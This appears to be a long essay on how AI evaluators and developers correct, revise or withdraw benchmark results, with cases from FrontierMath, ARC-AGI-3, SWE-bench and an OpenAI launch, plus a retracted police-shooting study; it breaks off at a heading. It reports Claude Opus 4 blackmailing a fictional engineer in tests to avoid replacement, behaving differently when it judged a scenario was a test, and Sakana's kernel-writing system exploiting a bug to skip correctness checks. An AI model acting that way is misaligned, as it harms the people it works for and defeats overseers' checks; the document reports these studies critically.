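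The first repairs to FrontierMath Tier 4 were small. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI found faults in two problems in January 2026 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* logs the details. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other was in the problem's wording, which made the saved answers unusable, so Epoch AI reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. All five models that gained credit were OpenAI's, but Epoch AI chose which models to rerun by score, not by company.

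On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after human review. The notice closely resembles the expression of concern that COPE recommends to journals. Readers learned that the scores were doubtful a month before corrected scores were available.

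On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If every correct answer to those 19 problems had been marked wrong, a mathematician who solved all 50 correctly would have scored 62% on the old Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, found that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Earlier claims that one model beat another therefore mostly still hold. Reports that took an old score as the share of such problems a model can solve are less reliable, because the score was probably too low. Epoch AI's own estimate that 20% of the problems were too hard is also incompatible with errors in 42% of problems, unless models had somehow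 been getting credit on a great many of the faulty ones.

Epoch AI has kept the first version online with "old" in its title and links to it from the new one. It also uses version numbers to distinguish different kinds of change. Version 1.1.0 raised the limit on how much text a model may produce while working on a problem tenfold, and Epoch AI then reran a selection of recent models. The January fixes became version 1.1.4, and the June revision became version 2.

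### A rescoring that changed the leader

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, and a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human. For each level, if the human baseline is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

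up to a cap. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets 1%.

The first version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper used the second-best human on each level as the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median human and raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). In the revised *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini is second with 0.40%.

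Because the formula squares the ratio, a modest change in the baseline has a large effect. If the median human takes 14 actions on the level above instead of 10, the AI's score rises from 1% to almost 2% without the AI playing any better. The baseline changed by different amounts on different levels, so models that did best on the levels where it rose most gained more. Neither the old ranking nor the new one meant much when every model scored below 1%, but earlier reports that Google's model led the field no longer matched their source.

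ARC Prize gave its reasons in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Users had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, and these exposed two problems. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so a baseline close to the best human result rewarded luck. The second problem was that a player who comfortably beat the humans on most levels could still finish below 100% because of one poor level. These are good reasons, unrelated to which company ranks first.

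ARC Prize's reporting of the change was less clear than its reasoning. It put the net effect at about half a percentage point for humans and AI, but no model in the paper's table can have gained that much, since the leading model rose from 0.25% to 0.50%. The half point presumably comes from other results, such as those on the public games. The revised paper also presents the new figures as scores "at release", although people saw different scores at release. Readers who want the original scores have to open the first version on arXiv.

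### A competitor audits the test

In the cases so far, whoever ran the test also repaired it. But in February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs that it had helped create in 2024. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct repairs, and that some of the benchmark's problems had been in leading models' training data.

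That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any among the other 362 tasks, which had not been checked. OpenAI recommended a newer and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too and judged about 30% of its 731 tasks broken.

A model has scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so the 30% of tasks that are broken cannot all be impossible to pass. About 219 of the 731 tasks are broken and 512 are sound. If the score covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed about 587 of them. Even if it passed every sound task, it also passed at least 75 broken ones, or about a third of them.

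A model can sometimes pass a broken task. Some checks are too lenient and accept a bad repair. Others are too narrow. They may require a function name that the instructions never mention, and a model can pass by guessing the name or remembering the original repair from its training. Passing many tasks with overly narrow checks is a bad sign, since an honest programmer would usually fail them. So the 80.3% could be too high or too low. On the sound tasks alone, the model's score could be anything from 72% (if it passed all 219 broken ones) to 100%. Calculating the exact score requires the list of broken tasks and the model's result on each.

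OpenAI sells models that compete on these tests, and it gains if customers stop looking at a test that a rival leads. That is a reason to check its audits, and anyone with the task files can do so task by task. The choice of tasks is a harder problem. In the February audit, OpenAI examined tasks that models often fail, where overly strict checks turn up. Overly lenient checks produce passes, so that sample would contain few of them. The audit is good evidence that the benchmark has strict checks that lower models' scores, but almost no evidence of how many points models gain from overly lenient ones.

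OpenAI's advice was a deprecation, which has limited force when it comes from a competitor. Old scores stayed in place, and other developers could still report new ones. This is probably for the best, because a developer that could retire a benchmark for everyone could do so when a rival was ahead on it.

### Companies that corrected themselves

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips. Sakana AI reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary code. People outside the company tried the kernels and found that at least one was slower than the code it was supposed to beat. The system had found a memory exploit in Sakana AI's test program that let some kernels skip the check for correct output.

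Within days Sakana AI posted an update that described the exploit, thanked the reader who had found it, apologised, and promised to revise the paper and the results. By the standard of the previous section, this comes close to a withdrawal, because the speedups were the main claim and the company no longer stood by them. Outsiders could find the fault quickly because Sakana AI had published the kernels as well as the speedups, and the test that exposed the fault could not have been run without them.

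In November 2025, Anthropic corrected a report on a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude. Anthropic had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A dated note at the end of the post changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The difference is roughly a thousandfold, but the report's main claim, that an AI had carried out most of the campaign's steps, doesn't depend on the rate, so a correction was the right remedy. The note includes both the old and new wording, so anyone who finds the first figure in a news article can see where it came from.

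Some system cards now have a place for notes on revisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts a change log ahead of its introduction, so readers see the revisions before the results.

Outside review is harder when the developer revises the document during the review. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, then received a changed version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if the public text changed in any way that affected its opinion. Without that promise, Anthropic could have kept citing METR's review for a text METR never saw, even with no intention to mislead.

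### The announcement of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then took the post down and put it back up with different numbers. Fortune reporter Emily Forlini compared the copies an internet archive had saved, the first at 2:23 p.m. Some numbers had changed again by the time her article appeared the following evening. The table is based on that article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

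| Test and model | Published values, in order | Net effect by 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better), Astra | 4.2% → 2% → 4.2% | None |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% → 9.4% → 12.2% | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% → 78% → 83% | Worse for Anthropic |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 80.5% → 83% | None |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% → 11.5% | Better for the older OpenAI model |
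| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% → 58.1% | Better for Anthropic |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% → 56.4% | Better for Anthropic |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% → 57.9% | Slightly better for Astra |

Journalists also had an embargoed draft in which Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The live post had 99.99%.

The changes did not all favor Astra. On the evening of the launch, a visitor saw a hallucination rate for Astra that was half the original figure and a much larger lead in mathematics, but most of that improvement was gone by the next day. Someone trying to flatter Astra would not have made the HealthBench changes, which helped Anthropic, or the ExploitBench change, which made OpenAI's new model look like less of an advance on its old one.

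OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were "our best estimate of available model performance". OpenAI had first blamed the post's removal on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage. It later said it had taken the post down for a reason it could not disclose, but which was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

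Noise explains some of these changes better than others. Tier 4 of the revised FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public, and all of the Tier 4 scores in the announcement are fractions of the other 41. Astra's 97.6% is 40 problems solved. Fable 5.1's count went from 36 to 32 to 34 across the three versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by one and then recovered. With only 41 problems, a score around 83% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so changes like these can easily occur between two honest runs. The same noise makes Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, which was four problems in the first version, eight in the second and six in the third, less precise than scores reported to a decimal place suggest.

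The changes in the hallucination rates are harder to attribute to noise. Both models' rates fell at the same time, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and later returned to exactly their old values. It looks as if somebody swapped in results from a different setup and later removed them. Whether chance could explain the falls depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a fall to 2% would be far too large to be chance. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 2 points, and the same fall could be chance. Astra's system card doesn't give the number of test items, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to Fortune, so nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation.

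OpenAI said it was looking into changing the ExploitBench score from 11.5% back to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers cannot buy. If the fixes were meant to show what is available, then by OpenAI's own explanation this one moved the score in the wrong direction.

The choice of harness mattered more than all of these edits. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that saves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI's figure of 99.99% is in line with the second. Comparing the draft's 98.6% with the later 99.99% shows a change of 1.4 points but not the 37-point difference between harnesses.

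### Logged corrections and silent edits

| Case | Who found the fault | How readers learned of the change | Where the old result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | METR | Log entry, then a full explanation | Chart of both sets, with public code and data |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | Epoch AI, with AI assistance | Warning a month ahead, then a changelog | Online, under the label "old" |
| ARC Prize, April 2026 | ARC Prize, from users' results | Blog post and changelog | First version of the paper |
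| Sakana AI, February 2025 | Outside users | Public update with an apology | News coverage of the first claim |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Not stated | Dated note on the post | Quoted in the note |
| OpenAI's Astra post, September 2026 | OpenAI | Fortune's article | Internet archive |

Over time, a log of corrections shows whether an organisation's mistakes tend to make scores too high or too low. METR's correction in March lowered the figures for the strongest models, and Epoch AI's in June raised them. If an evaluator's corrections kept raising the scores of the company that gave it access, anyone who read the log could notice. Silent edits leave no such record, and an archive is a poor replacement because it saves a page only when it happens to visit. After the 3:11 p.m. copy of the Astra post, the next one that Forlini cites is from about two hours later, and a number that changed and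 changed back in between would not appear in either copy.

OpenAI should have added a dated note to the Astra post when it revised the scores, even for a gain of 0.2 points in coding. A publisher can't be expected to annotate every draft, but the post was already public when most of these numbers changed, and a note would have taken little effort. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that he was not surprised, since the model version, its settings and the grading are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch. That is a reasonable defense of how OpenAI worked, but Chen himself would like companies to report what is different about a test whenever they revise a score.

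METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize all kept good logs of what they changed, but none of them recorded whether a developer had asked for the changes. There may have been no such requests, but readers can't tell from the entries whether a company pressed for a change. Sakana AI, by contrast, used one sentence to name the person who had found the fault.

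## Is misuse of a sound finding a reason to withdraw it?

An accurate report can still do damage. Suppose the non-profit's published figure of 62% for Model K holds up under every check, and a software firm then advertises that Model K "can replace 62% of your programmers". The test measured how well the model repairs single bugs, not whether it can do a programmer's whole job. The advertisement is a misrepresentation because it cites a sound finding as evidence for a claim the finding does not support.

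Suppose the non-profit also published its transcripts, and one of them shows how Model K got past the login check of a widely used program. A thief copies the method. This is harmful application without misunderstanding, because the thief read the report correctly. A clearer explanation of the test would help readers see through the advertisement, but clarifying the login method would only help other thieves.

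Neither the advertisement nor the theft is a reason to doubt the 62% figure, but people may still ask the non-profit to take the report down because of them.

### What a withdrawal tells readers

Withdrawing a sound finding gives readers the false impression that it is unsound. Someone who had used the 62% figure to choose a programming tool would then discard good evidence. The grounds for retraction that COPE gives journal editors concern the article and the conduct of the people who produced it, not a stranger's advertisement.

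Withdrawing sound reports also makes other withdrawals harder to interpret. Say a publisher has withdrawn 20 reports, 19 of them because they were wrong. A reader who sees that a report was withdrawn can be fairly confident that it was faulty. If the publisher then withdraws ten sound reports because people misused them, the share of faulty ones drops from 95% to 63%, and anyone whose report was wrong can hint that it was withdrawn because of misuse.

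Such a policy would also give power to people who misuse reports. A company that disliked its score could wait for a newspaper to exaggerate the result, then cite the exaggeration as grounds for withdrawal. The misuse might well continue even after the withdrawal, because copies of the report would still exist and people quoting it could claim that somebody had suppressed it. SciComm Bites, a science communication blog, passes on researchers' advice that publishers should keep even a retracted article available, because removing it can look like evidence of a conspiracy.

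The best reply to all this is that authors are partly responsible for how people read them, because they choose the headline and usually know which misreading is likely. When METR (2025) prepared its study of software developers' productivity, it thought there was a reasonable chance that many or most viewers would see only one chart. Those viewers would rely on the chart's title and never see a caveat in an appendix. If a headline has two natural readings and one of them is false, the authors have told part of their audience something false, whatever they meant.

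This is a good argument, but it shows that some apparent misuse comes from errors in the report, not that misuse is a separate ground for withdrawal. The evaluator can look for the sentence that the misuser relied on. If the report contains that sentence and the data don't support it, the report is wrong and needs a correction or a withdrawal. If the report prominently states the opposite, the misuser is at fault. An intermediate case is a title that a hurried reader would probably misunderstand, which the evaluator can change.

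### The retracted study of police shootings

In July 2019 the psychologists David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and three colleagues published a study of race and fatal police shootings in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Newspapers had listed the people killed, but nobody had comprehensively recorded who shot them. Over three years, the team spent more than 1,800 hours collecting data on the officers in 917 shootings from 2015. They found that an officer's race did not predict the race of the person shot once they controlled for the county's demographics and crime rates.

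The finding was worded differently in the paper's PNAS summary for lay readers: "White officers are not more likely to shoot minority civilians than non-White officers." The data could not support this claim about how often officers shoot the civilians they meet, because everyone in the data had been shot.

The political scientists Knox and Mummolo, in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, set out the gap with Bayes' rule, which converts one conditional probability into another. Leaving out the other circumstances of each encounter, and writing "officer" for the officer's race, it reads:

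$$\Pr(\text{shot}\mid\text{minority},\text{officer})=\frac{\Pr(\text{minority}\mid\text{shot},\text{officer})\;\Pr(\text{shot}\mid\text{officer})}{\Pr(\text{minority}\mid\text{officer})}$$

The summary described the left side, but Johnson and colleagues had estimated only the first term on the right. They had no data on the denominator, the share of minority civilians among the people officers of each race encounter. Princeton University's *A Cautionary Tale about Measuring Racial Bias in Policing* (2020) shows how much this can matter with an invented example in which two officers each meet 100 civilians.

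| Officer | Civilians | Encountered | Shot | Share shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| White | White | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Black | Black | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Black | White | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Each officer shot five Black and nine white people, so a dataset of victims shows no difference between them. Yet the white officer shot Black civilians at nine times the Black officer's rate.

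PNAS first rejected this critique, then published it on appeal in January 2020. Johnson and Cesario had already conceded the point about the summary in August 2019, but maintained that their findings largely stood. In April 2020 they issued a correction, writing that the sentence should have said that as the proportion of white officers in a fatal shooting increased, the person shot was not more likely to be from a racial minority.

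Knox and Mummolo called this an "opaque half-measure", according to Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020). The correction left in place the study's suggestion that hiring more diverse officers would be unlikely to reduce racial disparities in shootings, which its authors could not know without the same missing data. It also left in their statement that they had, "if anything, found anti-White disparities".

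Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had already cited the study in testimony to Congress in September 2019. She cited it again in the *Wall Street Journal* in early June 2020, shortly after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Eventually, 871 academics and researchers signed a petition against relying on the study in the debate over police reform. According to Quillette's *If The Findings Detract, You Must Retract* (2023), an essay that defends the study, PNAS had meanwhile commissioned an independent review, which found no fabricated data and no statistical errors serious enough for a retraction.

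On 6 July 2020 the authors asked PNAS to retract the paper anyway. In *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities in fatal officer-involved shootings”*, Cesario and Johnson (2020) wrote that they had been careless in describing what their data could show, and that their data and statistics were valid for the question they had tested. They said they were retracting the paper "given continued misuse", for which they cited Mac Donald's *Wall Street Journal* article.

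Conservative outlets took this as surrender to political pressure, and within two days the authors had amended the statement. Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020) compared the versions. The amended one dropped Mac Donald's name and added a paragraph denying that politics, threats or "mob" pressure had played any part. The new paragraph began "This was the sole reason", but the one before it still gave two reasons, the misuse and the authors' own carelessness. PNAS published the retraction by Johnson, Tress and colleagues (2020) on 10 July. When Cesario later answered Mac Donald, the authors were blaming their own wording. Quillette quotes him as saying "we overstepped with the inferences we made from our data".

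Mac Donald replied in *I Cited Their Study, So They Disavowed It* that she had quoted the paper's conclusion verbatim. She also denied having claimed that Black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot by police, as the authors implied she had. She attributed the disparity to differences in violent crime. She has a strong case about the quotation, because authors who publish a conclusion their data can't support are responsible for the mistake when a reader quotes it accurately.

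The authors had promoted that conclusion themselves. In a 2019 University of Maryland press release, Johnson said the data did not support the idea that white officers are more responsible for fatal shootings of minority civilians. He added that reducing the rates at which police shoot minorities would require addressing differences in crime rates. A year later, he and Cesario called a very similar use of their work misuse.

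The best case that the retraction was political appeared in a Quillette essay. A few months before the PNAS paper, Menifield, Shin and Strother had published a similar study in another journal. They too found no evidence that individual white officers were biased, and wrote that white officers "appear to be no more likely to use lethal force against minorities". Nobody campaigned against their paper, which had blamed "systemic" racism for the disparity and had not been taken up by conservatives. The essay concludes that politics must have caused the retraction, since only the political use differed.

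The two cases also differed, though, in that the PNAS paper had drawn a published mathematical critique, part of which its authors had conceded. The comparison still suggests that political use determined which paper people scrutinised. That is unfair to Johnson and colleagues, but it doesn't make their inference valid. If the other paper contains the same error, its journal should correct it too.

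The error was real, and the authors had admitted it ten months before the petition mattered to anyone outside the field. Whether the retraction was justified depends on the paper's main claim. If the claim was about who appears among the people shot, a much fuller correction that also removed the conclusions about bias and hiring would have been enough. If it was about how officers behave, which is how the authors presented it to the public, retraction was appropriate. But nothing new about the statistics emerged between the April correction and the July request, while the political attention had changed. By citing "misuse", the authors invited people to conclude that the finding was accurate but unwelcome.

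The editors of PNAS didn't settle this question. In their editorial *Scientific versus public debates*, Massey and Waters (2020) wrote that the remaining problem was "outside the realm of science" and concerned partisan use of the article (quoted in Quillette). Knox and Mummolo, in *A widely touted study found no evidence of racism in police shootings* (Star Tribune, 2020), quote the editors as writing that the authors had "poorly framed the article". Both statements can be true, but only poor framing is a reason to change the paper.

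Maryland kept its press release online under an editor's note so that readers could follow the full series of events. Michigan State removed its story at the researchers' request and left a short explanation, which is still on MSUToday's page *The truth behind racial disparities in fatal police shootings* (2019). Maryland's choice was better because it preserved some of the clearest evidence that the overreach began with the authors.

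### Blackmail in an invented office

Newspapers made a similar mistake about probabilities when they covered an AI safety test, but this time the testers had warned them. Anthropic described the test in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Claude acted as an assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as sharing Claude's values, Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

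Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic also reported that when the model had more options, it preferred ethical means such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Many headlines left this out and said that the AI resorts to blackmail when threatened with replacement.

The 84% is the chance of blackmail given this scenario. Estimating how often the model blackmails people in ordinary use also requires knowing how often a working assistant finds compromising secrets, learns it will be replaced and sees no other way to prevent it. The test did not measure that, just as the police data did not include encounters without a shooting. The finding was still important because it showed that the model could choose blackmail without anyone telling it to.

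In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed in 96% of runs. Anthropic released the code and wrote that it had deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, and that it knew of no such behavior in real deployments. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where the model wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

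Withdrawing the study because of the headlines would have removed the text that shows why they are wrong. However, the percentages are easy to misuse, because a headline has room for "96%" but usually not for "in a scenario built to leave no other option". A careful evaluator would therefore always put the condition in the same sentence as the number.

### METR, misread in both directions

METR's time horizons, described earlier, have a misleading name. A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. People tend to think it means the model can work alone for two hours, and METR answers "No" to this in the first question on its time horizons page.

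In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's lead authors went further and listed many conclusions that the measurements don't support. Horizons vary by type of work. For tasks that require seeing and operating a computer screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a two-hour horizon in software might correspond to one to three minutes on those tasks. A horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. The author still stood by the main result, the rate at which horizons have grown.

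This misuse is not a reason to withdraw the measurements. But the metric's name causes some of the misreading, and a list of answers below a chart reaches only people who visit the page. In its 2025 account of how it communicates, METR says many readers also thought the original paper covered all tasks, when it meant software tasks that a program can score. METR wished it had stressed this more in places such as the blog post. A subtitle on every chart, such as "difficulty of tasks, measured in human working time", would help.

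People misread METR's productivity study in the opposite direction. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed that AI had sped them up.

METR expected people to conclude from the slowdown it measured that AI tools are useless in general, which many of its own researchers did not believe. It considered a headline about developers overestimating their speedup, a finding with stronger statistical support and more likely to hold elsewhere. It decided against this because the slowdown was a real effect, and because playing it down would have depended on METR's own view of AI being right. Instead it led with the slowdown and put the study's conditions, including how experienced the developers were, in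 the title and subtitle of its main chart. The paper's title also gave the date, "Early-2025 AI".

That seems the right balance. METR had also published evidence that AI abilities were growing fast, so playing down the slowdown it found would have made its two lines of research look more consistent than they were. An evaluator that corrects only the misreadings it dislikes will mislead readers even if each correction is accurate.

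People quoted the result as current even after better tools had appeared, despite the date in the title. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
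| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In the new experiment, METR had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

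For example, a hypothetical developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI reduces her total time from 80 hours to 44, or by 45%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured effect is zero.

METR therefore thought its new estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup. It thought developers were likely faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. People misread this update too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes no effect.

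The old result also spread further than the new one. In Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalls that the original study was "all over the place" and admits to having only just found the February update. People who look up the study would see a notice at the top of the original report with a link to the newer data. They would also see a withdrawal, but it would falsely suggest that METR's measurements for early 2025 were wrong.

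### Bird flu and dangerous details

Clarifying a finding doesn't stop people from using it to do harm, and biologists faced this problem well before AI evaluators did. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. Both groups had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans.

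In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and mutations needed to repeat the work. The board did not accuse either group of getting its results wrong. Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments the following month.

In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

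The board reversed its position for several reasons. Officials who monitor bird flu could use the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Nobody had built a workable system for giving the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. Fouchier's revised paper also made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had believed. Clearer writing could correct that misunderstanding, which had caused part of the alarm. Whether the rest of the alarm was justified depended on a judgment of risk and benefit, and six board members still disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's paper.

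The board could change its mind because it had acted before publication, and withheld details can still be released later. Published details cannot be recalled, so withdrawing a finding does little to prevent its misuse.

When AI developers and government institutes test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, they now commonly publish how the model performed against experts or a danger threshold, and keep back the most sensitive tasks, prompts and transcripts. Some show a fuller version to governments or vetted reviewers. When a test uncovers a flaw in real software, the custom in computer security is to tell the software's maker first and publish the details once there is a fix. Others design the test to avoid dangerous material. WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024, tests knowledge related to hazardous work, and sensitive questions were removed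 before its release.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Outsiders exposed the fault in Sakana AI's speedups because they could run the kernels, but they can't run a secret test on dangerous biology. A reviewer with full access can partly make up for this by publicly confirming that the tasks were sound and that the redactions don't change the conclusion. The publisher should also mark what it removed and why, since companies redact reports to protect trade secrets too, and readers can't otherwise tell whether a detail was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

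### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The report was clear and somebody misstated it | Usually reaches fewer people than the misstatement |
| Changed headline | The title or summary invites the false reading | Old copies keep circulating |
| Redaction | Particular details would help someone cause harm | Outsiders can no longer check those details, and it does little after publication |
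| Restricted access | Some specialists need the dangerous details | Somebody has to choose who gets them and keep them secure |
| Withdrawal | The main claim is unreliable | Misinforms readers if the finding is sound |

The non-profit should publish a clarification in response to the advertisement about replacing programmers, preferably quoting the firm's claim so that people searching for it find the reply. It should also reconsider its own headline, which has no date and uses the word "real", which is too strong. It should log any change.

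The non-profit should redact the login trick, even though some people will already have copied the transcript. It should also tell the program's maker at once and leave the 62% figure in place. In rare cases, removing the dangerous details may leave nothing useful in the report. The non-profit can then take the whole report down, with a notice stating that it still believes the result and removed the report because the details are dangerous. The notice should not use the word "withdrawn".

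## What can a developer demand of evaluators who depend on it for access?

The non-profit could decide for itself what to redact because it had tested a model that anyone can use. Suppose Model K's maker invites it to examine the next version before release, in the company's offices and with access to training data and internal records. The non-profit would learn far more than it could from outside, but it would need the company's consent at almost every step, from choosing its team to publishing its report.

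### From one invitation to the next

The non-profit first signs a confidentiality agreement. Reuters, which saw one such contract, reported that some AI developers' contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much this restricts the non-profit depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the term covers only the model's design, the non-profit can still report nearly everything it learns about the model's behavior, but if it covers everything not already public, it includes the findings.

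The two sides then agree which models, dates and questions the non-profit may examine. A narrow scope can weaken a conclusion before anyone has written a word of the report. Say the non-profit wants to know how often the model tries to deceive the company's own staff when they use it. It reads $n$ transcripts picked at random and finds no attempt. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about

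$$\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 transcripts the limit is 0.1%, so a collection of a million could still contain about 1,000 attempts. The formula also assumes a random sample from the whole million. If the company chose the 3,000, finding no attempts in them is weak evidence about the rest, however carefully the non-profit reads them. A short visit also weakens the result, because the non-profit can't follow up anything that puzzles it.

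The company may pay the non-profit or give it API credits to use the company's models for free. Credits are less tempting than cash because the non-profit can't pay salaries with them. But an evaluator that needs a model to help read thousands of long transcripts may be unable to finish its evaluation without credits.

The company reads the draft report and may have the right only to comment on it, to redact particular passages, or to approve the whole report. Approval gives it the most power, because it can refuse without naming a secret it wants to protect. The company may also want to delay publication. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix findings before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole, but without a fixed limit a company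 could use it to hold back bad news until after a launch.

Finally, the company decides whether to invite the non-profit again, and the non-profit may keep that in mind. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

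A contract that hides a developer's funding can mislead readers even if it changes no scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Until the day of the announcement, a contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing that OpenAI funded the benchmark. Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that a contractor for Epoch AI then complained publicly that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

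Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on them. Epoch AI had kept back a hold-out set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen to check the company's results.

None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. The hold-out set can test this, because a model that had learned the answers to the other problems should do much worse on ones it had never seen. But outsiders can't check a verbal promise. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, called on the company to explain whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly.

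A company can have good reasons to pay for a hard test, and it may want the problems to measure its own progress. Hiding the payment is much harder to justify. If the payment had been disclosed, rivals might have guessed that OpenAI was working on mathematics, but they would have learned nothing about how o3 worked. Because it was hidden, the mathematicians could not take OpenAI's role into account when they decided whether to contribute. An evaluator can accept many restrictions on what it publishes about a model and still be useful, but if it can't disclose those restrictions, readers don't know how much to trust it.

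### Six days inside OpenAI

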